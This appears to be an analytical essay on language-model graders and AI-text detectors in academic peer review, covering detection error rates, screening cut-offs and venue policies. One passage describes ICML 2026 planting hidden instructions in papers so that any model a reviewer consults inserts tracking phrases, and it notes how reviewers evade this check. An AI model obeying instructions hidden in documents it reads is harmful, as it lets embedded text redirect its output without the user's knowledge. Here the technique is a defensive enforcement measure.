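The 1,220-paper experiment doesn't show that models favour their own text. GPT-4o mini's +0.5 is an average over six generators, four of them from companies other than OpenAI. Claude's papers did well with nearly every grader, so a high grade from Claude for those papers isn't evidence of bias. Gemma 3 27B is the only model that certainly both wrote and graded papers. The LLaMA generator and grader were different versions, and the Claude ones most likely were too.

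A proper test of whether Gemma grades its own papers too generously would subtract the other graders' average grade from Gemma's grade for each paper, then compare the average difference for Gemma's 20 papers with that for the other 100 AI papers. This would control for both Gemma's severity and the quality of its papers. But the sample is small. If the difference varied from paper to paper with a standard deviation of 0.6, the result would have a standard error of about 0.15, so only an effect of roughly 0.3 points or more could be distinguished from chance. Pataranutaporn and colleagues have posted their data and code, so other researchers could run this test without grading any more papers.

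## Language models as judges of AI authorship

An editor can also ask a grader whether an AI wrote a paper. Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked their four models this, and the models that tracked journal rank better were not consistently better at judging authorship. Gemma's grades followed rank closely, but it made the worst mistakes about authorship.

### Asking a model and running a detector

A general language model judges whether a text is AI-written the same way it grades a paper, by responding to a prompt, and it relies on whatever it has learned about what AI writing is like. A dedicated detector is a classifier trained on many texts labelled as human or AI. It gives each new text a score, and its user or maker sets the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written.

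The threshold lets the user control the false-positive rate, the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags. For example, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) trained its own detectors and set each threshold at the score that exactly 1% of 30,925 abstracts published before ChatGPT exceeded. A model that replies only "human" or "AI" has no threshold to set. If the model gives a score from 0 to 10, an editor can set one, but would still need to test it on papers of known origin to learn how many human-written papers it wrongly flags.

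Most of the tests below involve Pangram, a commercial detector. According to NeurIPS (2026), which used it to screen papers, Pangram splits a text into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI text. It flags a window if the probability exceeds 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged.

### The scores in the 2025 experiment

Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked each grader to rate whether an AI had written the paper, from 0 (definitely human-written) to 10 (definitely AI-generated). They report how much higher each group of papers scored than papers from the top 25 journals, after adjusting for length and field.

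GPT-4o mini separated AI papers from human ones most consistently. It gave AI papers much higher scores for AI authorship than human papers, including those from unranked journals. Gemma gave its highest scores to human papers from unranked journals, above the AI papers. Claude and LLaMA also tended to attribute the papers from unranked journals to AI, though less strongly.

Gemma gave the AI papers the highest scores of any grader, often more than 3 points above its scores for top-journal papers. For the other three graders, the gap was mostly 0.5 to 1.5 points. Papers written by Claude scored about 1 point above the top-journal papers with GPT-4o mini and more than 2 points above with Gemma. Any cut-off low enough to catch most of the AI papers would probably also catch many papers from unranked journals, so Gemma's larger gaps don't make it the better detector.

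An editor who relied on Gemma for both tasks would penalize these journals' authors twice, because Gemma gave their papers much lower quality grades and also judged them likely to be AI-written. The two judgements may not be separate. The question about AI came last in the same prompt as the four quality scores, so giving a paper low marks may have influenced the model's answer.

The researchers assumed that people had written the papers from unranked journals, but most of these papers appeared in late 2024 or early 2025, two years after ChatGPT's release. If some contained AI text, Gemma was partly right and GPT-4o mini failed to detect it. The field adjustment could also exaggerate Gemma's tendency to rate these papers as AI-written, because it compares them with econometrics papers, which Gemma may have rated as especially likely to be human-written.

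GPT-4o mini's success may not carry over to real submissions either. The AI papers were far shorter than real ones, and adjusting for length can't remove other signs that a paper is incomplete, such as missing tables. The study also reports average differences but not false-positive rates, so it doesn't show how many human authors each grader would wrongly flag at a given cut-off.

### Counting the wrongly flagged authors

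The number of false accusations depends on the false-positive rate and the number of human-written papers. In an invented example, a journal receives 1,000 submissions, each by a different author, and an AI wrote 100 of them. Two graders each catch 80 of those 100. Grader G wrongly flags 2% of the human-written papers, and Grader H wrongly flags 20%.

| | AI papers caught | Human authors wrongly flagged | Share of flagged papers that are AI-written |
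|---|---|---|---|
| Grader G | 80 | 18 | 82% |
| Grader H | 80 | 180 | 31% |

With Grader H, more than two-thirds of the accusations are false, even though it judges 80% of human papers and 80% of AI papers correctly. In general,

share of flags that are correct = *p* × *d* / [*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*],

where *p* is the share of submissions that an AI wrote, *d* is the share of those that the grader catches, and *f* is its false-positive rate. Rarer AI papers make the flags less reliable. If an AI had written only 20 of the 1,000 papers, Grader G would catch 16 of them and wrongly flag about 20 human authors.

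False flags can also be spread unevenly among authors, which an average rate doesn't show. Suppose 150 of the 900 human authors write papers like those in unranked journals, and Grader H flags 60% of them but only 12% of the other 750. Each group would get 90 false flags, for the same total of 180. Half of the false flags would then fall on a sixth of the human authors, the kind of error that Gemma's scores suggest.

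### General models against dedicated detectors

*Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) made an early comparison using peer reviews instead of papers. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B write reviews of ICLR submissions, then tried to distinguish them from the human reviews. The table shows the results for ICLR 2022, whose human reviews predate ChatGPT. Originality AI and the RoBERTa classifier have adjustable thresholds, so Yu and colleagues tested each at the false-positive rates of both general models.

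| Method | Human reviews wrongly flagged | GPT-4o reviews caught | Llama reviews caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked for a verdict | 20% | 80% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1, asked for a verdict | 5% | 24% | 76% |
| Originality AI (commercial detector) | 20% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Originality AI | 5% | 59% | 99.9% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 20% | 51% | 92% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 5% | 19% | 81% |

The commercial detector beat both general models at the same false-positive rate, but the openly available RoBERTa classifier did worse than GPT-4o. Yu and colleagues devised a method that measures how closely a suspect review resembles a new one that GPT-4o writes of the same paper. It caught 97% of GPT-4o's reviews at a false-positive rate of 5%.

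In explaining its verdicts, GPT-4o linked AI authorship to repetition, a formal tone and a lack of specific detail, and sometimes to signs that the writer was not a native speaker of English. Weak human writing can have all of these features, so similar reasoning could explain why Gemma flagged papers from unranked journals as possibly AI-written.

A more recent test on scholarly writing found a much wider gap. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) collected 306 abstracts from 2013–2015 in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. It used Gemini 3 Flash to produce three new versions of each, two by rewriting the abstract and one by working from the article. It then tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, and GPT-5 Nano, a small general model.

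| Method | Human abstracts wrongly flagged | AI versions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 81% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 56% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 47% | 65% |

GPT-5 Nano barely distinguished the two kinds of text. At its false-positive rate, it would wrongly accuse about 420 of the 900 human authors in the invented example. The two detectors' rates of zero come from only 306 abstracts, so their true rates could be as high as about 1%.

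Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram on a larger sample of 5,000 human-written abstracts from *PNAS*, and it wrongly flagged one. The 95% range for the true rate extends to 0.11%. At that upper limit, Pangram would wrongly flag about one of the 900 human authors. Jabarian and Imas (2025) had earlier compared three commercial detectors and a RoBERTa classifier in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They proposed that users first choose the highest false-positive rate they will accept. Pangram was the only tool that stayed under a cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy.

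Even purpose-built detectors can be unreliable. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several on academic writing by non-native speakers from 2018–2022 and found false-positive rates ranging from under 1% to nearly 100%. The worst detectors rely on how predictable each word is to a language model, and they flagged almost everything because careful, conventional academic prose is often predictable.

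General models have also improved. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a November study of the leading models, reports false-positive rates close to zero on 9,687 English documents known to be human-written. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 newer news articles that Pangram had labelled human, and some of those flags may have been correct. The mistakes of Gemma 3 and GPT-5 Nano are therefore not typical of every general model. But the 9,687 documents exclude text the researchers suspected was machine-translated, so the result is less reassuring for authors who translate their drafts into English.

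### When a new model arrives

A detector with a low false-positive rate can still miss a lot of AI text, and how much it misses depends on which model wrote the text. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 *PNAS* abstracts. Each model reduced an abstract to its main points, then wrote a new abstract from those points. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a 2026 model from Meta. If Muse-Glimmer had written the 100 AI papers in the invented example, and full papers were as hard to detect as abstracts, Pangram would catch about 20 of them.

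The detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno trained themselves failed in a similar way. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector trained on a company's earlier models usually caught more than 85% of the rewrites by that company's next model. But detectors caught only 26.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their closest predecessor. Detectors trained on newer models could also miss rewrites by older ones. Those trained on three versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

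An institution could run a separate detector for every model and flag a paper if any detector flagged it. This caught at least 98.6% of each model's rewrites on average. But although each of the 23 detectors had a false-positive rate of only about 1%, together they flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, equivalent to about 107 of the 900 human authors in the example. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

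These tests used abstracts from one journal and included no Claude models. Pangram has since retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno tested, so its miss rates may now differ. Even so, a detector's published accuracy is weak evidence of how well it detects text from models released after the test.

### AI text in ICLR reviews and economics papers

The best-known use of a detector on peer review is Pangram's analysis of ICLR 2026 reviews, reported in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025). Pangram, which sells the detector, ran a newer version called EditLens on every review. EditLens sorts text into five levels, from fully human-written through light, medium and heavy AI editing to fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

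As a check, the company ran EditLens on the conference's 2022 reviews. EditLens labelled none of them fully AI-generated and about one in 1,000 lightly edited. Even if it wrongly labelled one human review in 10,000 as fully AI-generated, such errors would account for fewer than ten of the 15,899. The company tested its own product, but Nakajima and Mizuno's result for another version of Pangram also suggests few false alarms. The count is more likely too low, because detectors miss some AI text.

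ICLR's papers contained less AI text than its reviews. Emi reports that 61% of submissions were mostly human-written and that 9% had AI text in more than half of their segments. NeurIPS reports that in its track for papers on datasets and evaluations, Pangram flagged at least half of the text as AI-written in 5.6% of sampled submissions in 2025 and 43.7% in 2026.

In economics, estimates of the share of AI-written papers depend heavily on what counts as one. Lu and colleagues cite the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, who counted papers in which a detector classified at least one passage as AI-written. Their share rose from almost zero in 2022 to about a quarter of National Bureau of Economic Research working papers and nearly half of the economics papers on the preprint server arXiv.

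Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, used a detector that Goldsmith-Pinkham had released, but with a stricter rule that flags a paper only if at least two passages score highly on each of two measures. It flagged 8.4% of the papers issued in 24 economics working paper series between January 2023 and October 2026. This figure is lower partly because the rule is stricter and partly because the sample includes papers from 2023 and 2024, when less AI text was in circulation.

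Journals show a similar rise. The biologist Richard She found almost no AI text in biomedical articles from 2021–2024, but 12.4% of those from 2025 had at least one passage that Pangram classified as AI-written. The share was 32% for papers from South Korean institutions, 26% for Chinese ones and 7.4% for American ones. Wu and Yao (2026) warn in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* that comparing every country and field with one pooled baseline can make ordinary differences in style look like AI use. False alarms are unlikely to explain most of the rise, since the rate for the 2021–2024 articles was near zero, but a separate baseline for each country would be a better check.

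False alarms are a bigger concern in another count of medical papers. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2% of papers in *JAMA Network Open* by March 2025. Before generative AI became popular, the detector had flagged up to 2.2% of each month's papers, so up to a fifth of the later flags could be mistakes.

### Who wrote a partly AI-written paper?

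Most of these tests compare human text with text that an AI wrote or rewrote. Many real papers mix the two, and a detector's result on them depends on how it treats mixed text. In the 2025 experiment, a score of 5 could represent either uncertainty about who wrote the paper or an estimate that an AI had written half of it.

Pangram's percentage can also overstate how much of a paper AI wrote. A paper can score 100% if every window contains enough AI text, even when a person wrote part of each window. NeurIPS compared the default windows with shorter ones of about 100 words on submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. With the shorter windows, the share of submissions scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, while the share scoring at least 50% fell only from 70.5% to 62.3%. Shorter windows locate AI text more precisely but miss more of it. Ten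 papers written entirely by ChatGPT averaged 100% with the default windows, 91% with 100-word windows and 62% with 50-word windows.

Studies differ on whether detectors flag human writing that a language model has lightly edited. NeurIPS had GPT-5.5 edit ten human-written passages in various ways, and Pangram flagged none of those that had received only the editing NeurIPS permits, such as proofreading. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 64% of older abstracts and 80% of recent ones after Gemini 3 Flash had refined them, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Their prompt asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes further than correcting grammar. The NeurIPS test also used only ten passages, so it could have missed a false-positive rate of up to about 25%.

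Counting partly AI-written text as AI also makes false alarms more likely for people who used no AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI". When the label "mixed" also counted, Pangram's false alarms rose sharply and GPTZero's rose only slightly, but GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the researchers also accepted its less confident labels.

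Even a perfect detector of AI prose would miss much of what AI contributes to research. About four in five of the disclosures that Fourie could classify mentioned work such as coding, data preparation or analysis, which doesn't show in the prose. In July–October 2026, 21% of the economics working papers disclosed some use of AI. Among papers since 2023 that have both measures, the detector flagged only 137 of the 992 that disclosed AI use, and 1,002 of the 1,139 flagged papers disclosed nothing. Some authors may have hidden their use of AI, and others may have thought that polishing a draft didn't need a mention.

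A single "human" or "AI" label would convey little about how Fourie's own paper was produced. According to its acknowledgements, Gemini 4 Argon drafted the text, Claude Fable edited it and coordinated the revision, and GPT-6 Astra helped with the code. A detector that flagged the paper as AI-written would be correct about the prose, but the flag would not show who chose the question or checked the results. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) similarly notes that many peer reviewers probably form their own judgement and then have an AI polish the wording, so a choice between "human" and "AI" oversimplifies who wrote the review.

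## What the choice of grader does to screening, and the rules venues have set

Suppose an editor receives 1,000 submissions, asks a grader for a top-five rating of each, and sends every paper that scores 4 (minor revision) or higher to referees. The averages and standard deviations in the 2025 experiment give a rough idea of how many papers would pass. If scores follow a bell curve,

share passed = 1 − Φ((cut-off − average) / standard deviation),

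where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. For GPT-4o mini, (4 − 3.69) / 0.58 = 0.53, and about 30% of the curve lies above that point.

| Grader | Average | Standard deviation | Passed at a cut-off of 4 | Cut-off that passes the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.69 | 0.58 | 30% | 3.99 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.74 | 0.77 | 37% | 4.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.77 | 0.69 | 87% | 5.13 |
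| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 5.72 | 0.56 | nearly all | 6.01 |

With two referees per paper, the editor would need about 600 reports after screening with GPT-4o mini and about 1,740 after screening with Claude. Screening with LLaMA would save the referees almost no work.

The bell curve is only an approximation, because the scale stops at 6. For LLaMA, the curve would put about 31% of papers above that maximum. The conclusion about LLaMA holds without the curve, because with this average and standard deviation, at most about 10% of papers can score 4 or below, whatever the shape of the distribution.

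The approximation also ignores the gaps between possible scores. The main experiment averaged three runs, so if each run gave a whole number, a paper could score 3.67, 4 or 4.33 but nothing in between. Given these gaps, GPT-4o mini would pass about 40% of papers if a 4 is enough, and about 21% if a paper must score above 4. New submissions would probably score lower than these mostly published papers, so an editor can't simply copy a cut-off from the experiment.

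### Percentiles fix severity but not ordering

An editor can remove differences in severity by ranking each paper among the same grader's other scores and forwarding the top 30%. The last column of the table shows roughly where each cut-off would fall. LLaMA's would be 6.01, which no paper can reach. In practice, many papers would tie at or near 6, and the editor couldn't use a percentile to choose among them.

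Using percentiles also doesn't remove differences in how graders rank papers. Suppose two graders each select 300 of the 1,000 papers, and their scores have a correlation of 0.49, as the AI scores did in the simulation by Baumann and colleagues. If the scores follow bell curves, the two selections will share only about 157 papers. Whether the other 143 papers on each list went to referees or back to their authors would depend on the choice of grader. At a correlation of 0.73, which Guo found between two versions of Claude Opus, the selections would still share only about two-thirds of their papers.

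A percentile rule also passes the same share of a weak batch as of a strong one. Lu and colleagues report that submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose 42% after the release of ChatGPT, and that its editors attribute nearly all the increase to heavily AI-written manuscripts. If the editor's 1,000 submissions grew by the same proportion, the top 30% would grow from 300 papers to 426, even if none of the new papers were worth sending to a referee. A fixed cut-off based on earlier submissions would prevent this growth only if the grader gave the new papers low scores.

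### How much a screen can gain

The screening model of Pataranutaporn and colleagues measures a screen by its separation, the gap between the average scores of good and bad papers divided by the spread within each group. The best cut-off also depends on how common good papers are and how much each mistake costs. Minimising the expected loss in the model gives

best cut-off = midpoint of the two means + (spread / separation) × ln(*B* / *G*).

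Here *B* is the share of bad papers times the harm from passing one, and *G* is the share of good papers times the harm from rejecting one.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 submissions are good and the separation is 0.8, about the gap that the leading graders in 2025 showed between the top and bottom groups of ranked journals. If rejecting a good paper is as bad as sending a bad one to referees, the best cut-off is so high that only one or two papers pass, because the screen is too weak to pick out rare good papers. No editor would want this, so editors must regard rejecting a good paper as much worse. If it is nine times as bad, the best cut-off falls at the midpoint.

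| Separation | Good papers passed (of 100) | Bad papers passed (of 900) | Share of passed papers that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 66 | 310 | 17% |
| 1.6 | 79 | 191 | 29% |

At a separation of 0.8, the screen spares referees about 620 papers but loses a third of the good ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many good papers the editor would lose without the grader, which the 2025 experiment didn't measure.

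An editor could also combine the grader's score with their own impression of merit instead of relying on the score alone. If each has a separation of 0.8 and their errors are uncorrelated, averaging them raises the separation to 1.13 and reduces the share of papers on the wrong side of a midpoint cut-off from 34% to 29%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that share falls only to 32%.

### Adding Gemma's quality score to GPT's authorship score

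To catch AI-written submissions, Pataranutaporn and colleagues favour combining Gemma's quality ratings with GPT-4o mini's judgement of whether an AI wrote the paper. But they report no test of the combined score, so its error rates are unknown.

Adding the two scores lets a high mark on one make up for a low mark on the other. Papers written by Claude scored up to about a point above top-journal papers for quality, after adjustment for length and field, and about one point higher on GPT-4o mini's AI-authorship scale. If Gemma gave such a paper the extra point for quality and the two scores had equal weight, that point would cancel the penalty for AI authorship. The polished AI papers that an editor most needs help with could therefore pass the screen.

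They also suggest using Gemma alongside GPT-4o mini for the authorship score, but this would bring back Gemma's tendency to misclassify papers from unranked journals as AI-written.

An editor could avoid both problems by keeping the scores separate and having a person look at any paper with a high authorship score, because humans will have written some of those papers. Separate scores also fit better with rules that permit AI use. The call for papers for AAAI-27, a large AI conference in February 2027, lets authors prepare manuscripts with generative AI if they take full responsibility for the result. An automatic deduction for AI prose would penalise those authors for something the conference allows.

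### Panels and shared errors

Differences in severity can distort a panel's verdict, so using several graders isn't necessarily safer than relying on one. With a cut-off of 4, LLaMA would pass nearly every paper and Claude would pass 87%. If a paper needs passes from three of the four graders, most papers would then need only one more, from either GPT-4o mini or Gemma. Averaging the raw scores doesn't help much, because the mean of the four graders' averages is 4.48, well above the cut-off.

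Subtracting each grader's average and dividing by its standard deviation puts the scores on a common scale, but it also magnifies small differences between LLaMA's scores, some of which are noise. An editor could instead weight each grader by how well it predicted referees' judgements of earlier submissions.

After this correction, the benefit of a panel depends on whether its members make different mistakes. The management graders trained by Gong and colleagues agreed with one another much more than people did, with a kappa of 0.50 to 0.60. If they used the four tiers about equally often, two of these graders would give the same answer for about 63% to 70% of pitches. Each was right a little over half the time, so if their errors were unrelated, they would have agreed on only about 39%. Gong and colleagues take the agreement as evidence that the training data contain a real signal. But a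 second trained grader also adds less information than its accuracy would suggest, whether the two share errors or the same pitches are easy for both.

Shared errors matter even more when several journals use the same grader. Suppose a good paper has a 34% chance of failing any one screen. If three journals use graders with unrelated errors, about 4% of good papers will fail all three. If they use the same grader and prompt, and that grader always gives a paper the same verdict, 34% will fail all three, so authors could no longer count on a second journal to correct the first one's mistake.

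Journals may already be adopting some of the same tools, though not for screening. Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the (Refine) equilibrium* (2026) quotes an announcement by Refine, a company that sells AI checks of research papers. Refine says that its technical verification is used by both the American Economic Association, which publishes the *American Economic Review*, and the Econometric Society, which publishes *Econometrica*. Both could miss the same error, but that is much less harmful than two journals wrongly rejecting the same paper.

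Lu and colleagues cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a grader's assessment can add information or repeat the model's blind spots, depending on how an editor shares it with human referees. AAAI-27 deals with this by letting reviewers see the AI review only after they have submitted their own, so their initial reviews can't simply copy its mistakes. Reviewers may still change their minds in the later discussion.

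### What venues allow

Lu and colleagues collected the rules of leading conferences and journals as they stood on September 30, 2026. The table below summarises most of them.

| Venue | Rule for reviewers |
|---|---|
| CVPR 2025 (computer vision) | May not use language models to write reviews at any step |
| *Contemporary Accounting Research* | May not use generative AI, even to polish a finished report |
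| *Journal of Financial Economics*, *The Accounting Review*, *Journal of Accounting Research* | May not upload any part of a manuscript; may use AI for limited help with the report if they disclose it |
| *Management Science* | May not upload a manuscript to a tool that could compromise confidentiality; must reach their own conclusions |
| *Review of Financial Studies* | May upload manuscripts only to tools that guarantee strict confidentiality |
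| *Journal of Finance* | May use AI to draft or edit reports and look up references, but must check the output |
| *American Economic Review* | May use AI if they disclose it and the tool will not train on the manuscript |
| *Econometrica* | May use AI to improve a report's language and organisation, but must read the paper and judge it independently |
| ICLR 2026 | May use language models if they disclose it |
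| ICML 2026 | Must follow either a ban or a limited-use policy, depending partly on the authors' choice |
| NeurIPS 2026 | May use an AI assistant only within a voluntary experiment |

The rules differ widely even within a field. A referee who drafts a report with AI can be following the rules at the *Journal of Finance* but breaking them at *Contemporary Accounting Research*. Nearly all the journals that permit AI, though, limit it to tasks such as editing and looking up references, and leave the assessment to the referee.

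Some venues run AI checks themselves. *Econometrica* uses an AI tool to look for technical and expository problems in papers it has conditionally accepted, but not to assess their contribution. The editors have judged a paper's importance by then, so a harsh tool will mostly add work for authors rather than change which papers are published. AAAI adds an AI review to each main-track paper, but its publication policies allow human reviewers to use AI tools only to improve their wording.

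As Lu and colleagues summarise them, these rules cover confidentiality, disclosure and the tasks a model may do, but none specifies a model or version. ICLR requires authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model. According to the description of the NeurIPS experiment, its assistant is a custom interface and the organisers will log every exchange, but the model behind it isn't named. ICML requires "privacy-compliant" tools, which can mean a paid service that doesn't train on users' data or a model on the reviewer's own computer. Two reviewers could meet this requirement with models that differ greatly in severity.

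### The ICML 2026 experiment

ICML 2026 let authors choose whether to ban language models completely from the review of their paper. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (2025), Agarwal, Dudik and the other organisers explained that they offered the choice because the field was divided, with some researchers seeing an opportunity and others "a grave danger to the future of academia". Authors who required the ban also had to be willing to follow it when they reviewed. The alternative policy allowed reviewers to use a model to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to find the paper's strengths and weaknesses or write the review.

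The organisers assigned some of the policies at random, and *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. For 16,877 papers, about 71% of the main track, authors allowed limited LLM use, and the organisers moved a random 10% of these papers to the ban. Acceptance rates were 27.0% for the papers moved to the ban and 26.5% for the rest. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale of 1 to 6.

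In a second comparison, the organisers randomly assigned policies to 1,920 reviewers who were willing to follow either one. On the 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups, limited use raised scores by 0.002 points, with a 95% range of −0.067 to 0.071. Reviews under limited use were about 5.5% to 7% longer across the two comparisons. In the first comparison, the area chairs, who oversee reviewers, rated reviews slightly higher under limited use, but adjusting for length halved the difference. They did not rate them higher in the second.

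Many reviewers didn't follow their assigned policy. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway. Of those under the limited-use policy, 91.5% reported some use, and 36.5% reported at least one use that the policy explicitly prohibited. The survey had 1,486 respondents, including 1,311 reviewers out of nearly 18,000, so these shares may not represent all reviewers. It also excluded people the conference had already caught breaking the rules.

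Some reviewers ignored the policies, so the experiment measures the effect of the policies themselves. The effect of using a model could be larger. According to the survey, the limited-use policy raised the share of reviewers using a model by 69 percentage points. If the policy affected scores only through this extra use, dividing the 95% range by 0.69 gives an effect of about −0.10 to 0.10 points for each additional user.

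The detector Pangram found a much smaller difference in the text. Among randomly assigned reviewers, it classified 48.2% of a sample of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under limited use, a gap of about 13 percentage points. If the policy affected scores only by adding AI text to those extra reviews, the range for the effect on their scores would be about −0.5 to 0.6 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that changing the rule barely affected average scores, but it can't rule out a sizeable effect of AI-written text on the scores of reviews that contained it.

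It also provides little evidence about graders. Reviewers under the limited-use policy could choose their own models but were not allowed to ask them for a verdict. Even if some reviewers broke that rule, the effects of generous and harsh models could cancel out in the average.

### Catching reviewers who break the rules

ICML enforced its ban by hiding instructions in the submitted files. If a reviewer gave a paper to a language model, the instructions told the model to include two phrases, drawn at random from about 170,000, in its output. The organisers then searched the reviews for these phrases and checked each match by hand. They estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that the method would wrongly flag even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban.

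*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 of their authors had broken the rules as reviewers. The hidden phrases appeared in only about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, far below the 22.5% of surveyed reviewers who admitted using a model. Checking for the phrases can't catch someone who removes them, or who asks a model about a paper and then writes the review without it.

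The ban probably reduced language model use, but it also gave the remaining users a reason to hide which model they used. A conference that supplies its own AI review has more control because it can choose one model and use it for every paper.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI conference produced an AI review of each of 22,977 papers in 2025, in less than a day and for under $1 per paper. The model examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and could search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

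The reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace human reviewers. Without scores, a harsh model could not directly push a paper below a cut-off, but it could still influence decisions by listing more faults. In the survey that followed, 13.8% of responding committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed.

Respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points above human ones for identifying technical errors, on a scale from −2 to 2. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, but 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. The most common written complaint was weak judgement of the big picture, which fits the finance results of Lu and colleagues.

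The overall gaps between AI and human reviews are based on different mixes of respondents. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but 29% of those about AI reviews, and they may judge people who criticised their work more harshly. Respondents also knew which reviews were AI-written. Biswas and colleagues report results for authors and committee members separately too, and authors had the stronger preference for the AI reviews.

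Biswas and colleagues showed how much the instructions matter by comparing the full system with a single prompt on published papers into which GPT-5.4 had inserted 783 errors.

| Type of planted error | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
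| All | 43% | 64% |

The stage devoted to significance caught 53% of the significance errors, but the system lost some of them when it combined its findings into one review. These results cover only the planted errors that the reviews caught, so they don't show how many false criticisms the reviews made. They do suggest that knowing which model a grader uses isn't enough to judge it, because the prompts, tools and order of the steps can also change what it finds. An editor therefore needs to test the whole system.

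### Fixing, testing and disclosing the grader

AAAI disclosed more about its model after the reviews than before them. In its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), AAAI told authors that the system used a large reasoning model from OpenAI, but did not name it. AAAI also promised not to update the system during the review cycle, and said that the developers had run it several times on the same inputs to check its consistency. Biswas and colleagues, in a report published the following April, identified the model as GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. In the call for AAAI-27, the organisers say they will revise the system but do not name a model.

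The promise not to update the system matters because a new version can change which papers pass the same cut-off. In the finance study, GPT-4o gave at least 90% of papers a correctness score of 8 or higher. GPT-5's scores averaged about 6.7, so a journal that required an 8 would have rejected far more papers after switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5. If the switch came during a review cycle, similar papers could receive different decisions depending on when the journal graded them.

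Naming only the product may not prevent this, because a provider can change the model behind the name. Gong and colleagues warn that exact reruns of their tests may give different results for this reason. Lu and colleagues name dated versions, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, so other researchers can request the same version while the provider still offers it. A journal can keep a model with downloadable weights indefinitely, but that model may be a weaker grader.

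The strongest argument against full disclosure is that authors could game the grader. If they had the exact model and prompt, they could keep revising a paper until its score passed the cut-off, whether or not the research improved. Biswas and colleagues withheld their exact prompts for this reason, and Lu and colleagues advise journals to keep control of both the prompt and the model. But secrecy also prevents authors and outside researchers from checking the grader for bias. A reasonable compromise is to disclose the model, version and test results, keep the exact prompt private during the review cycle, and give independent auditors access to it.

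Testing should use the journal's own past submissions, with authors' identities removed. Lu and colleagues point out that only the journal can do this, because no one else holds the referee reports. If the true pass rate is 30%, a sample of 100 papers gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and a margin of 5 points takes about 320 papers. Before changing model versions, the journal could run both on the same sample, compare the overall pass rates and count how many decisions change.

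The journal also needs to keep checking papers the grader rejects, because otherwise it won't know which of them were good. It could send a random sample to referees without revealing the score. In the earlier example with a separation of 0.8, the screen rejects about 624 papers, about 34 of them good. A sample of 60 would contain only about three good papers, so a journal would need to combine results from several cycles to measure how many it is losing.
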